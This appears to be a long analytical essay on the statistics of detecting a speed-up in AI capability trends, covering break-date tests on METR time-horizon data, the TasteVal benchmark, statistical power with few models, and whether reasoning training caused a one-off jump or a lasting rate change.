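An analysis on the forum LessWrong fitted one line and then two joined segments to the logarithm of the time horizon for METR's record-setting models. BIC was lower for the two segments. As a check, the analysis repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time with a random 20% of the models removed, and concluded that the two-segment trend clearly fitted better.

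One commenter asked whether this would always happen, since an extra parameter can always improve the fit, for instance by matching the last point exactly. The author replied that this was why they used BIC, which penalizes extra parameters. That answers the objection in principle, but the penalty is weak with so few points.

The commenter also called BIC an arbitrary way to build in a prior, which is an opinion, held before seeing the data, about how likely a break was. When the author asked for an alternative, the commenter first said it was hard to do much better than looking at the chart. As a more rigorous approach, the commenter suggested stating the prior odds openly, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line, and updating them by how much more probable the data are under one trend than the other.

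BIC approximates this calculation. If BIC is lower by D for two segments than for one, the data are roughly e^(D/2) times as probable under two segments, given a standard assumption about which parameter values are plausible. Someone who starts at 4 to 1 against a break would need a BIC difference of about 2.8 before thinking a break more likely than not. However, the approximation relies on a large sample. With a dozen points, the assumption about plausible values can affect the answer, so the objection has more force.

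In a separate forum comment, Korenblit described a fuller Bayesian analysis of METR's data that allowed for errors in the human task times. The best break was again in early 2024. Korenblit then weighted the trends with and without a break to best predict data left out of the fit, and the trend with a break received 64% of the weight. The two fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win". The estimated slope rose more than sevenfold, from 0.41 to 3.14. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would raise the slope only 1.75 times, so the size of the estimated break is hard to take literally.

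Another commenter on the LessWrong analysis, who had worked on this kind of regression in the 1980s and 1990s, warned that hinge dates are unstable, especially when the two slopes are similar. The commenter asked how the date varied when models were missing and predicted that it would move by several months. The author reported these percentiles from the repeated fits:

| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
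|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break date | 2023.00 | 2024.14 | 2024.31 | 2024.35 | 2024.36 |

The median is in late April 2024, and half the dates lie between late February and early May. The 5th percentile is at the start of 2023, 16 months before the median, so in at least one run in 20, removing a fifth of the models moved the break back more than a year. The 75th and 95th percentiles are only a few days apart and fall just before 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. This suggests that the position of a single model limits how late the break can be. The author argued that an error of a month or two would still put the break before o1-preview's release in September 2024, but the lower tail shows that the error could be much larger.

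The true uncertainty is also larger than the spread in the table. Each run uses 80% of the same set of models, so the runs overlap heavily. For a simple average, the spread across such subsets would be only half the standard error. That exact factor doesn't apply to a break date, which is a less regular statistic than an average, but there is no reason to expect the spread to reflect the full uncertainty.

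Economists have had similar trouble dating breaks. Casini and Perron report that the usual confidence intervals miss the true date too often when the break is small, while a more reliable method can give intervals that cover the whole sample. In Hansen's lecture, the usual method gives a three-year interval for the break in US growth, and the more reliable method gives a 30-year interval. Hansen recommends plotting the sum of squared errors against the break date. A sharp V indicates a well-identified date, while a shallow curve, as in the growth example, suggests a weak break or none.

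Removing models at random tests whether the result depends on a few particular models. Unlike sup-F, it doesn't test whether noise alone could have produced the bend. If the bend comes from noise spread over many models, most subsets will contain the same noise and show the same bend. To find out how often noise alone produces such a bend, the analyst has to simulate noisy series around a straight line and search those for a bend.

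### TasteVal's test for a break

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran that kind of simulation in *TasteVal*, using a different measure of AI ability. Their benchmark tests how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. The model proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code. On each of eight tasks, they compare the model with the best of at least two human experts. Their main measure is the compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5.

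The fit uses 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out, whether or not each one beat all earlier models. GPT-5.4, for example, is included even though it scored lower than GPT-5.2. Keeping only the models that set records would bias the fit towards measurements that were high by luck, and this choice avoids that.

Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated the Chow F at every model's release date that left at least three models on each side. The largest value was 26.5, on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. A trend with a break there explained 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the multipliers, up from 82% with one line. To see how large F could get by chance, they resampled the residuals from the single line to make 3,000 series with no break, and repeated the scan on each. Fewer than one in 1,000 gave an F of 26.5 or more. The doubling time was 14.0 months before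 the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0).

They ran the same scan on a second measure, the performance multiplier, which compares a model's final score with the expert's and ignores how much computing it took to get there. The largest F was 7.2, on the same date, but the p-value was 0.12, so they kept a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months. With 17 models, the simpler rules would have reached a different conclusion:

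| Rule | F needed | Compute multiplier (F = 26.5) | Performance multiplier (F = 7.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow test with a fixed date, 5% level | 3.8 | Break | Break |
| BIC, counting the date as a parameter | 4.2 | Break | Break |
| Andrews's table, middle 70% searched, 5% level | 5.9 | Break | Break |
| Simulation of the whole search | Depends on the data | Break (p < 0.001) | No significant break (p = 0.12) |

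At any one date, an F of 7.2 or more would occur by chance only about 0.8% of the time if the errors were normally distributed. But the scan covers up to 12 dates, so the chance of seeing such a value at at least one of them could be as high as 9%. The simulation, which does not assume normal errors, gives 12%. The performance trend may still have changed, but these data are too weak to establish it. A BIC comparison would have favoured the break by about 4 points, which an analyst could easily have taken for good evidence.

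Jaffe and Sherburn also accounted for the search when they estimated the new doubling time. They resampled the tasks, and the runs within each task, 1,000 times and chose the break date again each time. The break fell on 11 December 2025 in 48% of the samples, on the release date of GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and on other nearby release dates in most of the rest. With the date fixed at 11 December, the 95% interval for the doubling time would have been 2.3 to 4.8 months. Choosing the date again in each sample widened the interval by about a third, to between 1.7 and 5.0 months.

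An interval calculated with a fixed break date covers only the uncertainty about growth that would remain if that date were correct. *The kinematics of global warming* reports such intervals. They are less of a problem with hundreds of monthly observations than with 17 models, where moving the date by one release can remove a noticeable part of the recent segment. In TasteVal, the lower limit on the doubling time moved much more than the upper one, so most of the added uncertainty is about whether recent growth has been faster than estimated.

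The result also held up when Jaffe and Sherburn changed the analysis. Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.12 and GPT-5.2, released within weeks of it, had 0.28, so some of the break could be a jump in level. But when they required the two segments to meet, the median doubling time after the break was 2.5 months, close to the 2.7 months in their main set of draws. The evidence for a break was weakest when they left out the two newest models. F then exceeded the 5% threshold in 82% of draws, compared with at least 91% for every other variation they tried.

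Like METR's, these intervals keep the set of models fixed, so they don't account for chance in which models came out when. In the simulated series, each model's distance from the line is also independent of its neighbours'. If progress tends to drift above or below trend for a year at a time, a straight trend will produce large F values more often than it does in the simulation. Casini and Perron note that correlated errors of this kind can make break tests unreliable.

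A general speed-up in AI does not appear to fully explain the break in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale for many benchmarks, instead of time. If all capabilities had sped up together, the multiplier should have kept rising at the same rate per ECI point. It doubled every 15.7 points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points from GPT-5.2 onward (p = 0.003). Either models improved at designing experiments faster than at other things, or the same improvement in skill raises the compute multiplier more near expert level.

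TasteVal cannot confirm or rule out the 2024 break in METR's data. The scan requires at least three models before a break, and TasteVal's first three fitted models are GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, so the earliest date it could have found is the release of o3 in April 2025.

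## How many data points a claim of changed pace needs

A test can miss a real change of pace because it has too little data. A test's power is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size, and its false positive rate is the chance that it reports a change when there was none. Both depend on how much the pace changed, how widely the models scatter around the trend, how long a period they cover, and how many of them provide independent information, so no single number of models is always enough. With plausible scatter, six models released over a year are usually too few to distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one, while eight released over 21 months are usually enough.

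### Six models or eleven

Suppose six models come out at regular intervals over 12 months, the line fitted to their horizons has a doubling time of four months, and the scatter is half a doubling, so a typical model lies about 40% above the line or 30% below it. The slope is 0.25 doublings a month, and the usual formula gives it a standard error of 0.050.

The 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, a multiplier taken from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom (six models minus the two parameters of the line). It is larger than the usual 1.96 because six points give only a rough estimate of the scatter. The interval for the slope therefore runs from 0.112 to 0.388, which means a doubling time between 2.6 and 9.0 months. Seven months is well inside that range.

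With 11 models over 24 months, the standard error falls to 0.020 and the multiplier to 2.26. The interval is then 3.4 to 4.9 months, which excludes seven. The table shows how much each factor contributes. Its last column gives the power, which is how often the interval would exclude seven months if the true doubling time were four.

| Models | Time span | Scatter (doublings) | 95% interval around a four-month estimate | Power |
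|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 months | 0.5 | 2.6–9.0 months | 38% |
| 11 | 12 months | 0.5 | 2.9–6.2 months | 67% |
| 6 | 24 months | 0.5 | 3.1–5.5 months | 89% |
| 11 | 24 months | 0.5 | 3.4–4.9 months | over 99% |
| 6 | 12 months | 0.25 | 3.1–5.5 months | 89% |
| 11 | 24 months | 1.0 | 2.9–6.2 months | 67% |

Six models over two years are more informative than 11 models over one year. Halving the scatter helps exactly as much as doubling the time span.

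Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With six models over a year, the interval excludes seven months only if the estimated doubling time is about 3.6 months or less. If the true doubling time is four months, the estimate can be significant only if it overstates the speed-up.

METR's first hint of a faster pace in 2024, a doubling time of 104 days (3.4 months), came from about this much data, and *METR Time Horizons* calls it "pretty speculative". If six models were evenly spread over 12 months with a scatter of half a doubling, the interval around that estimate would be 2.3 to 6.5 months, which just excludes seven months. If they covered only nine months, the interval would be 2.1 to 9.2 months, which includes seven. Neither calculation accounts for people singling out 2024 after seeing the results.

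These calculations also assume the old pace was exactly seven months, but Kwa and colleagues' interval for it was 171 to 249 days, or 5.6 to 8.2 months. The interval from 11 models over two years lies below that range, but the one from 11 models over one year overlaps it.

Estimating the old pace from recent models alone is much harder, because the revised suite has only two models from before 2024, both versions of GPT-4, released about eight months apart. With a scatter of half a doubling, the slope between them has a standard error of 0.088 doublings a month, while a switch from a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one raises the slope by only 0.107. This estimate of the earlier pace stays too uncertain for a clear comparison, however many models come out later.

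### Smaller changes take longer to detect

Researchers often plan a study to have 80% power. The next table shows how many models that takes if a record-setting model comes out every three months, which is close to the recent rate on METR's chart. It assumes a scatter of half a doubling, a known old doubling time of seven months, and a single test at the end.

| New doubling time | Models needed | Months from first to last |
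|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 21 |
| 5 months | 11 | 30 |
| 6 months | 18 | 51 |

Each new model adds a point and also lengthens the series, so the standard error of the slope falls roughly in proportion to n^(−3/2) for n models. The number of models needed to detect a change in slope is therefore roughly proportional to the size of the change to the power −2/3, and detecting a change half as large takes about 60% more models. Even so, it would take more than four years to establish that the doubling time had shifted from seven months to six, and the pace could easily change again in that time.

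Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found the same −2/3 power in a different setting. They modelled AI progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times. Under steady progress, the average wait between improvements stays the same. Under accelerating progress, each improvement shortens the average wait for the next one by a constant factor. An observer sees the first n waiting times and then decides which kind of progress produced them. For the observer to be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case, the number of waiting times has to be about

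n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. If each improvement raises the rate by 10%, the observer needs about 15 of them. If each raises it by 1%, the observer needs about 69.

This is a best case, because the observer knows the starting rate and the exact size of the acceleration to look for. Li and colleagues suggest that an unknown starting rate would raise the requirement by a factor of about 1.6, though they have not proved it. They prove that no fixed number of observations is enough to detect every acceleration, because a small enough one can't be distinguished from steady progress. Anyone who claims that the data are sufficient therefore has to state the smallest change that matters.

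The formula also implies that when progress comes in a few large steps, even an observer who needs only a handful of observations could detect a change of pace late. In one example, each improvement doubles the AI's capability, and the feedback eventually leads to runaway growth. By the ninth improvement, only about 9% of the originally expected time is left.

### A simulated test of early detection

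Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used simulations to test how soon they could detect an acceleration in benchmark results. Their method puts many benchmarks on one scale by estimating a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. They simulated models whose capabilities grew steadily until a chosen date and then grew two, four or eight times as fast. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the original pace.

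They gave each simulated model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, added noise, and dropped scores close to 0% or 100%. They then re-estimated the models' capabilities from the remaining scores, as they would with real data. Their detection rule, which they applied mainly to the frontier models, was to find the best-fitting break and count an acceleration as detected if the slope at least doubled there.

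With moderate noise, this rule detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference. This may be because the later segment contains only a few models in the first months after a break, so its slope can change a lot by chance. A rule that uses only the ratio of the slopes, and not their uncertainty, can then raise an alarm quickly whether or not the pace has changed.

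The rule's false positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, someone who puts the chance of a speed-up at 20% should raise it only to about 40% after an alarm, even if the rule never misses a real speed-up. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the rule to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They describe the method as ad hoc and suggest that techniques from time-series analysis or sequential testing could make it more reliable.

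The two-to-three-month figure is a poor guide to how soon METR's chart could reveal a change. The simulations assumed hundreds of models and dozens of benchmarks, for example 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. At that rate, 15 models come out every three months, though not all at the frontier, while METR's chart gains about one record-setting model. The example settings also assumed noise in a model's capability equal to only about one month of progress, whereas a scatter of half a doubling equals three and a half months at METR's original pace.

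Ho and colleagues then applied the rule to real results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best-fitting break was in April 2024. Capability on their scale rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of their twofold threshold.

A ratio of 1.95 is little evidence against a speed-up just because it falls below 2, since that threshold is arbitrary. A fall in doubling time from seven months to four is only a 1.75-fold speed-up, so with enough data the measured ratio would almost always fall below 2 even though the change was real. But 1.95 isn't strong evidence for a speed-up either, because 38% of the simulations without any change exceeded 2, so at least that many exceeded 1.95. To judge the real result, an analyst would have to simulate steady progress with the same models, benchmarks and noise as the real data, and count how often a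 ratio of at least 1.95 appears.

### When eleven models count as six

The intervals in the worked example assume that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others. In practice, a developer often builds several models in a row with similar methods. If those methods happen to suit METR's tasks, all of these models will be above the trend. For a long series in which neighbouring models' distances from the line have a correlation of r, the effective number of models is roughly

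n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With a correlation of 0.3, 11 models provide about as much information as six independent ones. For models spanning 24 months, the interval around a doubling time estimated at four months is about 3.1 to 5.5 months instead of 3.4 to 4.9. An analyst who assumes independence would report the narrower interval and overstate the evidence.

Another problem is that, as Fithian points out, all the horizons on the revised suite come from the same 228 tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. Testing another model adds a data point but no new tasks, so it does not correct an error that unusually easy or hard tasks cause in every recent model's horizon.

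METR's revision of its task suite shows how this can affect the slope. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes steepened the trend line, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models' abilities had not changed, and METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

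*METR Time Horizons* says that this update confirms the faster trend. But METR kept 155 of the 170 original tasks, those tasks make up two-thirds of the revised suite, and most of the models were also the same. METR notes that its confidence intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, so agreement between two overlapping suites is weaker confirmation than it seems. The update is better evidence than the original six points because it includes later models and more long tasks, but it is not an independent replication.

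Checking the trend after every release also raises the false positive rate. If an analyst tests a running average at the 5% level after each new batch of data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. Refitting a trend line after each model creates much the same problem. Li and colleagues warn that their error rates apply only to a single decision and must not be reused for a test after every improvement.

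Analysts also have more than one trend to check. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, one reader thought the 80% horizons showed fast growth up to o3 and then a return to the older, slower pace. The 50% horizons showed no such clear slowdown. Another commenter preferred to wait for METR's estimates of the February 2026 models and the generation after them before judging the trend. Choosing in advance when to make the next judgment, as this commenter did, avoids much of the problem as long as people keep to it.

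An analyst who plans to check the data five times can correct for the repeated testing by running each test at the 1% level, as Boldea and Hall suggest when testing for several breaks. The interval for 11 models over 24 months then widens to 3.2–5.4 months, which still excludes seven months. The interval for 11 models over 12 months widens to 2.6–8.3 months, so the analyst can no longer distinguish the two rates using that series.

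### A longer record with the same problem

Choosing the date of a change after looking at the chart also makes a weak result look stronger. Climate scientists, who have much more data, have long argued about this problem. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) tested whether warming had sped up again since the acceleration of about 1970. In one of their series, with 54 yearly temperatures from 1970 to 2023, a break in 2012 gave the largest difference in slope. Warming rose from 0.019°C a year before the break to 0.029°C a year after it, an increase of 53%.

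That difference was only 1.53 times its standard error. If the researchers had fixed the date in advance, it would have needed to be about 2.01 times to be statistically significant. Because they had searched for the date, it needed to be 3.11 times, a threshold they found by simulating 100,000 series with no change. A break in 2012 would have reached that threshold only if the warming rate had more than doubled.

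The search raised the threshold by 55%. If the same factor applied to evenly spaced AI models, choosing "2024" from the chart would mean needing about a third more models, so the eight in the earlier example would become about 11. The exact factor would differ for a short series, so this is only a rough estimate.

Beaulieu and colleagues also calculated how long the climate record would have to be for a change in slope to be significant. For a break in 2010, the estimated slope would have to rise by at least 84% with data up to 2024, 58% with data up to 2030, and 39% with data up to 2040. If the true increase were exactly equal to one of these thresholds, noise would push the estimate below it about half the time.

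They also show that ignoring the correlation between neighbouring points can change whether an analyst finds an acceleration. Their fit to the record since 1850 included an acceleration in 2012 when they treated each year's deviation from the trend as independent, but not when they allowed for the correlation.

In March 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf reached a different conclusion in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* by reducing the scatter. They estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun's output, and subtracted them from the temperature data. In the raw data, the change was not significant at the 5% level even with 2024 included. In the adjusted data, a break in 2013 or 2014 was significant at the 1% level in all five temperature datasets. Without the record-hot years 2023 and 2024, it was significant at the 5% level in only two of the five.

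However, the adjustment is itself uncertain. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but notes that the statistical tests do not account for errors in estimating the natural effects. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, made the same objection in Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* and still saw no statistical evidence of an acceleration. The objection is reasonable because treating an estimated correction as exact makes the adjusted data look more precise than they are.

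Unlike climate scientists, AI evaluators can test an old model again on more tasks to reduce the measurement error in its horizon, but only while the model is still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the revised suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others and because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the testing software.

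## Why a one-off jump can look like a faster rate

Even a clear break in the trend could be either a one-off jump or a rate change. Only results from later models can distinguish the two, and the more gradual the jump, the longer that takes.

### A jump and a rate change in one equation

The two unconnected segments of a changepoint search amount to one equation with a term for each kind of change:

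y = a + b₁x + c × (1 if x ≥ τ, otherwise 0) + b₂ × max(0, x − τ)

As before, x is the release date in months, y is the horizon in doublings, and τ is the date of the change. The size of the jump is c doublings, and b₂ is the lasting change in slope. A pure one-off jump has b₂ = 0, and a pure rate change has c = 0. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a jump of one doubling brings every later milestone forward by seven months. If the doubling time instead falls to four months, the lead over the old trend grows by nine months every year.

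Data from a short window can't estimate both the jump and the change in slope precisely. Suppose six models come out at regular intervals over 12 months, three on each side of a known break in the middle, with a scatter of half a doubling. The standard error of the jump, c, is then 0.85 doublings, almost as large as a jump of one doubling. The standard error of the change in slope, b₂, is 0.21 doublings a month, twice the difference between the rates for seven-month and four-month doubling times (0.107). A single line through all six models has a much smaller standard error for its slope, 0.050, but that slope includes the effect of any jump.

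### A jump that gives a four-month doubling time

Put the six models at months 0, 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 and 12, and let the doubling time be seven months throughout. At month 6 something adds one extra doubling, so the last three models are all one doubling higher than they would have been. The least-squares slope is the true slope plus a contribution from the jump:

b = 1/7 + c × Σ(xᵢ − x̄ for models after the jump) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

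The three later models are 1.2, 3.6 and 6 months after the average date, a total of 10.8. The squared distances from the average date, in months, sum to 100.8 across all six models. With c = 1, the jump therefore adds 10.8/100.8 = 0.107 to the slope of 0.143, giving 0.250. That is a doubling time of exactly four months, although the doubling time was seven months both before and after the jump.

The fit would also look good, because ordinary scatter of half a doubling would hide the misfit. Without noise, the model furthest from the line is 0.37 doublings away, a difference of about 29% in its horizon.

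The position of the jump makes some difference. A jump between the fifth and sixth models would give 4.9 months instead of four. But the length of the window matters more, as the example shows when ordinary growth continues at the same spacing:

| Window | Models | Fitted doubling time after a one-off jump | After a true rate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 24 months | 11 | 5.3 months | 4.0 months |
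| 36 months | 16 | 6.0 months | 4.0 months |

Someone who read the values in the middle column as they came in might report that progress had sped up and then slowed down, when the only change was a one-off jump.

Fitting only the models released after the jump is quicker than waiting for the average to drift back, and the jump doesn't affect their slope. In the 24-month example, this leaves eight models over about 17 months. With a scatter of half a doubling, an analyst could distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one roughly four times in five. However, the analyst has to know when the jump happened and be sure that it was over before the fitted period began.

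### When the jump is gradual

If the same extra doubling arrives in three equal steps, with the third, fourth and fifth models, the fitted doubling time is 4.1 months, almost the same as before, but no model is more than 0.14 doublings (10%) from the line. The gap in the middle of the series, which was the only visible sign of a jump, nearly disappears. If the boost lasts for the whole window, the gap disappears completely, and the models lie exactly on a steeper line until the boost ends.

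METR's series is likely to show a gradual rise because companies adopted reasoning training at different times. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Even if the method gave each company a single jump, the record across companies would climb in several steps. Ho and colleagues use a detection method that assumes one breakpoint, and they say that real accelerations may be more continuous and need other methods.

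### Why the boost from reinforcement learning might be temporary

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning (RL) to reward it for solving problems. RL used little computing power at first, so developers could increase the amount it used much faster than their total computing power. That can't continue once RL takes up a large share of the total.

According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 only four months after o1. The article based its estimate of the absolute scale on DeepSeek-R1, which had benchmark scores similar to o1's. R1's reinforcement learning stage took an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations, about a fifth as many as its base model's pretraining. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ operations.

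The gap was therefore at least 170-fold. Tenfold growth in RL compute every four months is 1,000-fold a year, while total training compute grew about fourfold a year. At those rates, RL compute would close a 170-fold gap in about 11 months, and its growth would then slow to fourfold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of RL compute, as curves published by OpenAI suggest, the yearly capability gain from adding RL compute would fall to about a fifth of its earlier size.

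According to the article, a shortage of suitable problems could end RL's growth even sooner. But much of the progress in reasoning models may have come from better data and algorithms, in which case it could continue after compute growth slows. The estimate for R1 is also an unreliable guide to OpenAI's models, since Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well on benchmarks with an RL stage that used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining.

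One version of the catch-up argument, made on LessWrong, says the effect moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year, which is a jump of at most 1.7 doublings on a seven-month trend. *METR Time Horizons* allows for a much larger jump. It supposes that horizons double every 3.5 months for two years before the slowdown it predicts for 2026 or 2027. Horizons would then be about ten times as long as without the boost, or two years ahead of the old trend. It also says growth could speed up further instead of slowing.

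Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* provides an independent estimate of the size of the jump. It estimates that GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three mathematics and science benchmarks. A comparison of two Claude models gives a similar figure, with a range from 1 to 100. At fourfold growth a year, compute takes about 20 months to increase tenfold, or perhaps a year if algorithmic improvements are included. A jump of one or two doublings in time horizon is therefore plausible, although agentic software tasks may respond differently from mathematics problems. The article also predicts that returns to further reasoning training would stay high for at least another year, so it supports a large initial jump without implying that the gains ended there.

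OpenAI's models offer an unusually direct look at RL, because the company appears to have kept the same pretrained base for a long time. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and for 18 months their gains came from RL and other training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but capability scores of 127 and 149. METR's horizons for these models on its first suite give the following doubling times:

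| Model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | Doublings since previous model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 2.08 | 3.2 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 1.27 | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 0.55 | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | 0.33 | 10.5 months |

The catch-up argument predicts fast growth followed by a slowdown. But the last two steps are small compared with the uncertainty in each horizon. On the revised suite, METR measured 121 minutes for o3 and 214 for GPT-5, which shortens the doubling time for that step from 6.7 months to 4.5. The overall record also didn't slow down along with OpenAI's. Five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the first suite.

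### Two S-curves in place of an exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turn the idea of a temporary boost into a formal model. They multiply two components, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × B(t) × [1 + γ₂ × R(t)]

B(t) is base ability and R(t) is reasoning ability at release date t, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their scale. R is zero for AI models without reasoning training. Each ability follows an S-curve that starts out exponential, is steepest at an inflection point halfway up, and then levels off. The reasoning term raises the horizon when it first appears and speeds up growth while R is climbing, so the statistical model includes both a jump and a period of faster growth.

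In a fit to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the inflection point for base ability fell on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning took over when base ability was levelling off, and progress will level off too unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

At an inflection point on this scale, growth in minutes per month is at its highest, but growth in doublings slows much earlier. The proportional growth rate of an S-curve is its initial rate multiplied by the share of the curve still to climb, so it has already fallen by half at the inflection point. Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified product of evenly spaced S-curves, which grows exponentially, then more slowly as each component levels off, and finally stops. Growth in doublings can only slow down in this version, so the theorem shows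 how successive technologies could keep progress going but can't account for a speed-up in 2024. The fitted model can account for one because its reasoning term starts near zero.

The evidence for the S-curves is how closely they fit the horizons, which Ge and colleagues measured by the mean squared error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error | Fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
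| One S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes | Smallest squared error in minutes |
| Two S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes | Highest probability of the observed passes and failures |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Smallest squared error in the logarithm |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes | Same as two S-curves |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Same as two S-curves |

This comparison is very weak, for reasons Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. All the errors are in-sample, meaning they are measured on the same 15 models used to fit the curves. Two S-curves have six parameters and METR's exponential has two. The single S-curve wins partly because it was the only one fitted to minimise the error in the table.

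A model with two exponentials can match a single exponential as closely as desired if γ₂ is small enough, yet its error is more than eight times that of METR's line. The fitting method must therefore explain much of the ranking, so the table can't show that the data favour S-shaped growth. Measuring squared errors in minutes also gives almost all the weight to the newest models. Predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes, would add only 2 to a curve's mean squared error.

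Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. The single S-curve in the newer paper has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, already in the past. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the leading horizons were then around 100 minutes, so this one levels off at roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 exceeded that within days of the last model in the fit. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the result doesn't refute the curve on its own, but it suggests that the inflection date meant little.

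The two-curve version is harder to test with the same data because its second inflection point comes more than six months after the last model in that data, and its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. Ge and colleagues say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their paper supports the claim of fragility, but it doesn't show that growth was about to slow.

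### How a training method could change the slope for good

A time horizon can be thought of as a base ability multiplied by whatever gain the later training provides. On a logarithmic scale the two add up:

log₂(horizon) = log₂(base) + log₂(gain)

Reinforcement learning (RL) raises the growth rate only while the gain it provides keeps growing. If RL makes every model four times as good, the trend jumps once by two doublings and then continues at its old slope. If the gain instead grows from fourfold to eightfold to sixteenfold over successive years, it adds one doubling a year to the slope.

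More compute is only one way for the gain from RL to grow. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and argued that they couldn't afford another millionfold increase. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the data on RL scaling are limited and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If developers get more out of the same compute each year, the gain can keep growing after RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute. Better base models may also make RL more effective, though nobody has measured how much this contributes to the time-horizon trend.

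Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress did not simply return to its old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison period already includes the suspected speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

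METR attributed most of the extra speed to AI helping with the research. The result is therefore weaker evidence about RL than it first appears, because the boost from RL could have faded while another source of progress replaced it. On a chart of capability over time, a series of temporary boosts with no gaps between them looks the same as a lasting rate change. Extrapolating the faster trend from such a series assumes that the next boost will arrive before the current one fades.

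The question of whether the trend shows a jump or a faster rate came up again with the new data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models with a jump at the first Mythos model, a larger kind of model than Anthropic had built before. With the jump included and the mid-sized Sonnet models left out, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay accepts that METR had ruled out a jump alone, but including a jump term still reduces how much of the rise is attributed to the slope, as in the six-model example.

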